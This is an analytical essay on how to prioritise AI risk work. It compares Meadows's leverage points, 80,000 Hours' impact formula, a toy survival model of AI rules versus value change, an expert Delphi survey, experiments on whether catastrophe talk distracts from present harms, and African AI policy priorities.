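Meadows was lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on what would happen if population and industry kept growing on a finite planet. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to intervene in a system* (1997) reprints her first essay on leverage points, which she defined as places in a complex system, such as a company, an economy or a living body, where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything.

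Her later list has twelve leverage points. *Drivers of sustainability transformations* (Linnér and Wibeck, 2021) lists them in order of influence, with number 12 the weakest. The AI examples in this table are not hers.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | Raising the computing threshold in California's law |
| 9–11 | Reserves, physical structure and delays | Building spare capacity into the power grid |
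| 7–8 | Feedback loops that restrain or reinforce change | Taxing the profits that let a leading company pull further ahead |
| 6 | Who has access to information | Making developers report incidents |
| 5 | Rules, including incentives and punishments | Letting a regulator block a model |
| 4 | The power to change the system's structure | Deciding who may rewrite those rules |
| 3 | The system's goals | Judging a company by something other than revenue |
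| 2 | The paradigm, or outlook, that the goals come from | No longer treating efficiency as the final standard of worth |
| 1 | The power to step outside any paradigm | Being able to doubt one's own outlook |

Goals might matter more than rules. For example, if a hospital's managers want to see as many patients as possible, and a new law requires appointments to last at least ten minutes, they will try to save time elsewhere, perhaps on follow-up calls. If their goal were healthier patients, many would lengthen appointments without a law.

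The symptom thesis is mainly about ranks 2 and 3. But not all AI regulation is at the bottom of Meadows's list, because a duty to report incidents changes who knows what, and a law about who may amend the rules is only one rank below goals. To show what information can do, Meadows described a Dutch suburb of nearly identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall. Families with the meter in the hall, who walked past it every day, used about a third less electricity.

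Meadows also thought that the most powerful leverage points were the hardest to move. One person can change their outlook in a moment, she wrote, but a society resists challenges to its paradigm more than it resists anything else.

### Evidence for the ranking

Meadows based the ranking on her experience modelling systems. She said she wrote the first version on a flip chart during a frustrating meeting about world trade, and she told readers not to treat it as a recipe. Linnér and Wibeck, who study how societies change, found little consensus among researchers about how to bring about deep change deliberately. They also dislike talk of "levers", because it suggests that pulling one will produce the desired result.

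Researchers often support Meadows's view by pointing out that people rarely try the deeper changes. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, by Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, reviewed 301 studies of attempts or proposals to make food and energy systems more sustainable, and grouped her twelve points into four categories. Numbers and physical structure accounted for 41% of the interventions, feedback loops for 17%, and rules, information and power for 37%. Only 5% concerned a system's goals or paradigm. This is good evidence that the deeper changes are neglected, at least among researchers, but it doesn't show that they would work better. People may study them less because they are harder to carry out.

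Climate policy offers a more direct check, since taxes and standards are at the bottom of the list. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues looked for large falls in emissions after 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They found 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In ABC News' *What has worked to fight climate change*, Koch said subsidies and regulations didn't bring major cuts unless governments also put a price on pollution.

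So a supposedly weak kind of intervention was key to most of the big successes. The level of the price mattered too. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) explains that carbon pricing hasn't consistently cut emissions from electricity in developing countries, partly because the prices were too low.

Someone who agrees with Meadows could answer that 63 successes is few for 1,500 policies, and that no government in the study tried changing its economy's goals, so the study can't compare that approach with the policies governments did try. They could also say that a country's first carbon tax belongs at rank 5 because it changes incentives, and that only later adjustments to the rate belong at rank 12. That reading of the list is reasonable, but if the same tax can be placed at either rank, the ranking is very hard to test.

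The ranks may also depend on one another. *A leverage points perspective on sustainability* suggests that superficial changes sometimes prepare the way for deeper ones, and sometimes can't work until a deeper change has happened. A carbon tax, for example, might get people used to the idea that polluters should pay, or it might fail because people who still see cheap petrol as a right vote out the government that introduced it.

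### What one more person can do

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, uses the effective altruists' three standards of size, neglect and likely progress. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns them into a sum. It measures likely progress, which it calls solvability, by the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort. It divides by the number of people already at work because the first ones usually take the best opportunities:

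good done by one more person ≈ (good done by solving the problem × share solved by doubling the effort) ÷ people already working on it

The following calculation uses invented figures, though the 10,000 is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI.

| | Rules for advanced AI | New organising values |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the problem | 100 | 300 |
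| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 0.1% |
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Good done by one more person | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Changing values is the larger and more neglected problem in this table, but one more person does about three times as much good by working on AI rules. This assumes that doubling the effort on values would solve 0.1% of the problem. If it would solve 1%, one more person would do about three times as much good by working on values instead. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, and 80,000 Hours treats even a tenfold difference between two problems as a close call.

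Meadows's list and this test lead to different answers mostly because only the test accounts for difficulty. Meadows ranked changes by how much effect they would have if they happened. The test multiplies that effect by how much progress extra work would make, and even Diego gave the metacrisis only 2 out of 10 on this second factor.

How many people already work on values is also open to dispute. Perhaps a thousand people worldwide describe their job as changing civilisation's organising values, but many millions of teachers, clergy, advertisers and political campaigners try to influence values every day. 80,000 Hours would count only the thousand, but lower the score for solvability because the millions will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

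Attempts to change people's attitudes can also backfire. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them into behaving better. More than 30 states adopted it. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, but similar young people who didn't take part improved even more, so the programme probably increased crime.

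The test tends to favour narrow problems over broad ones, as its inventors admit. Malaria scores higher than "global health", for example, because a narrow definition can pick out the most promising part of a broad problem. "Stopping AI from helping to make a virus" will therefore usually score higher than "changing what civilisation values". A fairer comparison would set the virus problem against a specific reform, such as putting workers' representatives on company boards, which changes who sets a company's goals and has been law in Germany for decades.

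The results also depend on beliefs that many people reject. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI first, people using AI to seize power second, and pandemics third. It says this ranking assumes that AI will transform the world, perhaps soon, that future generations matter, and that it is worth working on problems where success is very uncertain. Without those beliefs, factory farming and global health would move up. For someone who cared only about people alive today but expected human-level AI by 2030, AI would plausibly stay at the top. Since April 2025 the organisation has focused on advanced AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, so its rankings of those problems will become less reliable.

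### Rules soon or values later

Neither method accounts well for time, which matters a great deal if catastrophe could come before values change. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and all other causes together have a 0.2% chance. Civilisation then has a 98.8% chance of surviving each year, and its chance of lasting a century is 0.988^100, or about 30%.

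One group of people works on rules for AI. The rules take effect after five years and halve the risk from AI, which lowers the total risk to 0.7% a year:

0.988^5 × 0.993^95 ≈ 0.94 × 0.51 ≈ 48%

Another group works on values. It needs 40 years, but the new values then halve every risk, which lowers the total to 0.6% a year:

0.988^40 × 0.994^60 ≈ 0.62 × 0.70 ≈ 43%

The rules do better because they start 35 years sooner, even though new values are slightly more effective once they arrive. To match the rules, the new values would have to arrive in about year 21, which is the value of *T* at which 0.988^*T* × 0.994^(100 − *T*) equals 48%.

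Values do sometimes change almost that fast. In Gallup polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. But that was one belief in one country, and most people gave up nothing by changing their minds. A country that stopped trying to keep up with its rivals could lose a great deal.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only the assumption it names. The second row uses a much lower estimate of the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters in a large tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

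| Assumption | Do nothing | Rules for AI | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 48% | 43% |
| AI's risk comes to 3% over the whole century | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| AI's risk is 3% a year for 30 years, then zero | 33% | 48% | 35% |
| New values have an even chance of never arriving | 30% | 48% | 36% |
| The rules collapse after 20 years | 30% | 33% | 43% |

If AI is a small part of the danger, halving the risk from AI achieves little, and working to change people's values is the better choice even though it takes longer. But if AI's danger is concentrated in the next few decades, values would change too late to prevent most of the damage.

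New values may never come, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait for them. Even if they could arrive in year 10, they would need about an 85% chance of arriving at all to match the rules.

In the last row, which is the best case for the symptom thesis, a society with unchanged values eventually repeals its AI rules or lets companies ignore them. Rules on leaded petrol and CFCs have lasted for decades, but rules on AI would probably face stronger opposition. However, with the original figures, rules that lasted would need to cut AI's risk by only about 38%, instead of half, to match new values.

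Society can pursue both rules and new values. If the rules hold until year 40 and new values then replace them, civilisation's chance of lasting the century is about 51%. If the rules also stay in force after that, and the new values halve the remaining risk, the chance is about 60%. So someone who thinks that only new values can last still has a good reason to want rules in the meantime. Some critics fear that rules would reduce the pressure for deeper change and so delay it. With the original figures, rules would be worth having even if that delay lasted all century, because rules alone give better odds than new values alone.

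The model leaves out how much difference anyone's work would make. Guaranteed rules add 18 percentage points to the chance of survival, and guaranteed new values add 13. A campaign that made the rules 10 percentage points more likely would add 1.8 points. A campaign for new values would have to make them about 14 percentage points more likely to add as much. It is quite hard to imagine one campaign making a civilisation that much more likely to change its values, but it is also hard to know how much any campaign changes the chance of a law.

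### What 272 experts fear

Expert opinion gives a rough check on whether halving AI's risk is realistic. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

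The experts considered 24 risks from AI over five years and rated those they knew about, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They gave one set of answers for a world that carries on as usual, and another for a world where governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five most severe:

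| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, as usual | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

The concentration of power came fourth, only 0.02 points behind the leading risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included it, which put it second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

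Two of the five worst risks, racing and the concentration of power, are old social patterns that AI makes worse, which could fairly be read as support for the symptom thesis. But the experts also thought that practical efforts would reduce the danger from racing by more than half, without remaking civilisation. For the concentration of power, they expected the chance of catastrophe to fall by only about two-fifths. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside a model can't fix this, and that it needs competition policy and protection for workers.

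The probabilities are likely too high. Specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than good general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Nearly four-fifths of the experts came from Europe or North America. A loss of $100 billion would be terrible but nowhere near the end of civilisation, so these figures can't serve as the model's yearly risk. Most importantly, Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study is much more useful for judging scale than for deciding where one more person should work.

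### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics think that warnings about future catastrophe take attention away from people whom AI is harming now. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. If the critics are right, working on distant dangers has a downside that none of the sums above include.

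*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Everyone then rated the different risks.

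The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also drew concern away from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. This table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
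| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction to what the critics expect. After allowing for the number of outcomes they tested, Hoes and Gilardi could confidently distinguish only the first, +0.18, from chance. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance and did not reappear in a larger experiment. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

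This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about politics. The participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while ministers and foundations have to divide limited time and money. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

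*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger generally adds to concern about others. This is plausible for some policies, but less so for research budgets. For example, a law that makes developers report incidents helps both people who fear a runaway system and people who fear a biased one.

Laws about present harms may also be easier to agree on. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions about AI with pessimistic ones, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about existential risk but only 37% of pairs about jobs. People who expect different things from AI at work can still support the same help for those who lose their jobs.

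### Priorities in countries that buy their AI

Most countries don't build advanced AI, so their governments face a different choice. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined 35 speeches and other statements by African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy put heavy emphasis on economic development. Attention to safety varied much more, and Iluobe and Selvan rated it low in six of the thirteen countries.

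Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased software and surveillance, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power and the loss of human oversight. When African governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant proximate risks.

One explanation is that a government short of hospitals and power stations has more urgent problems than distant dangers. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and philanthropist, has said that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, said that his country's "slumber" worried him more than AI did. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but answer that some of AI's harms have already arrived. During Kenya's 2022 elections, doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions.

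The paper treats present and structural risks as complementary, because present harms can make structural ones more likely. If voters can't tell which recordings are real, they will find it harder to hold a government to account, and power becomes easier to concentrate. The argument is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it. The evidence about priorities is also fairly rough. It rests on two researchers' reading of the documents, and a strategy may promise far more than a ministry can deliver. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low.

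Under the complementary view, a government still has to decide what it can usefully do. Kenya can pass its own law on faked recordings, but it needs allies to make an American company test a model before release. Few African governments take part in the forums where countries discuss such rules, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan want the others to join such forums now, before richer countries settle the standards. Safety testing would be a good place to begin, because tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African languages and infrastructure, and researchers in Nairobi or Lagos are better placed than those in San Francisco to write tests that work there.
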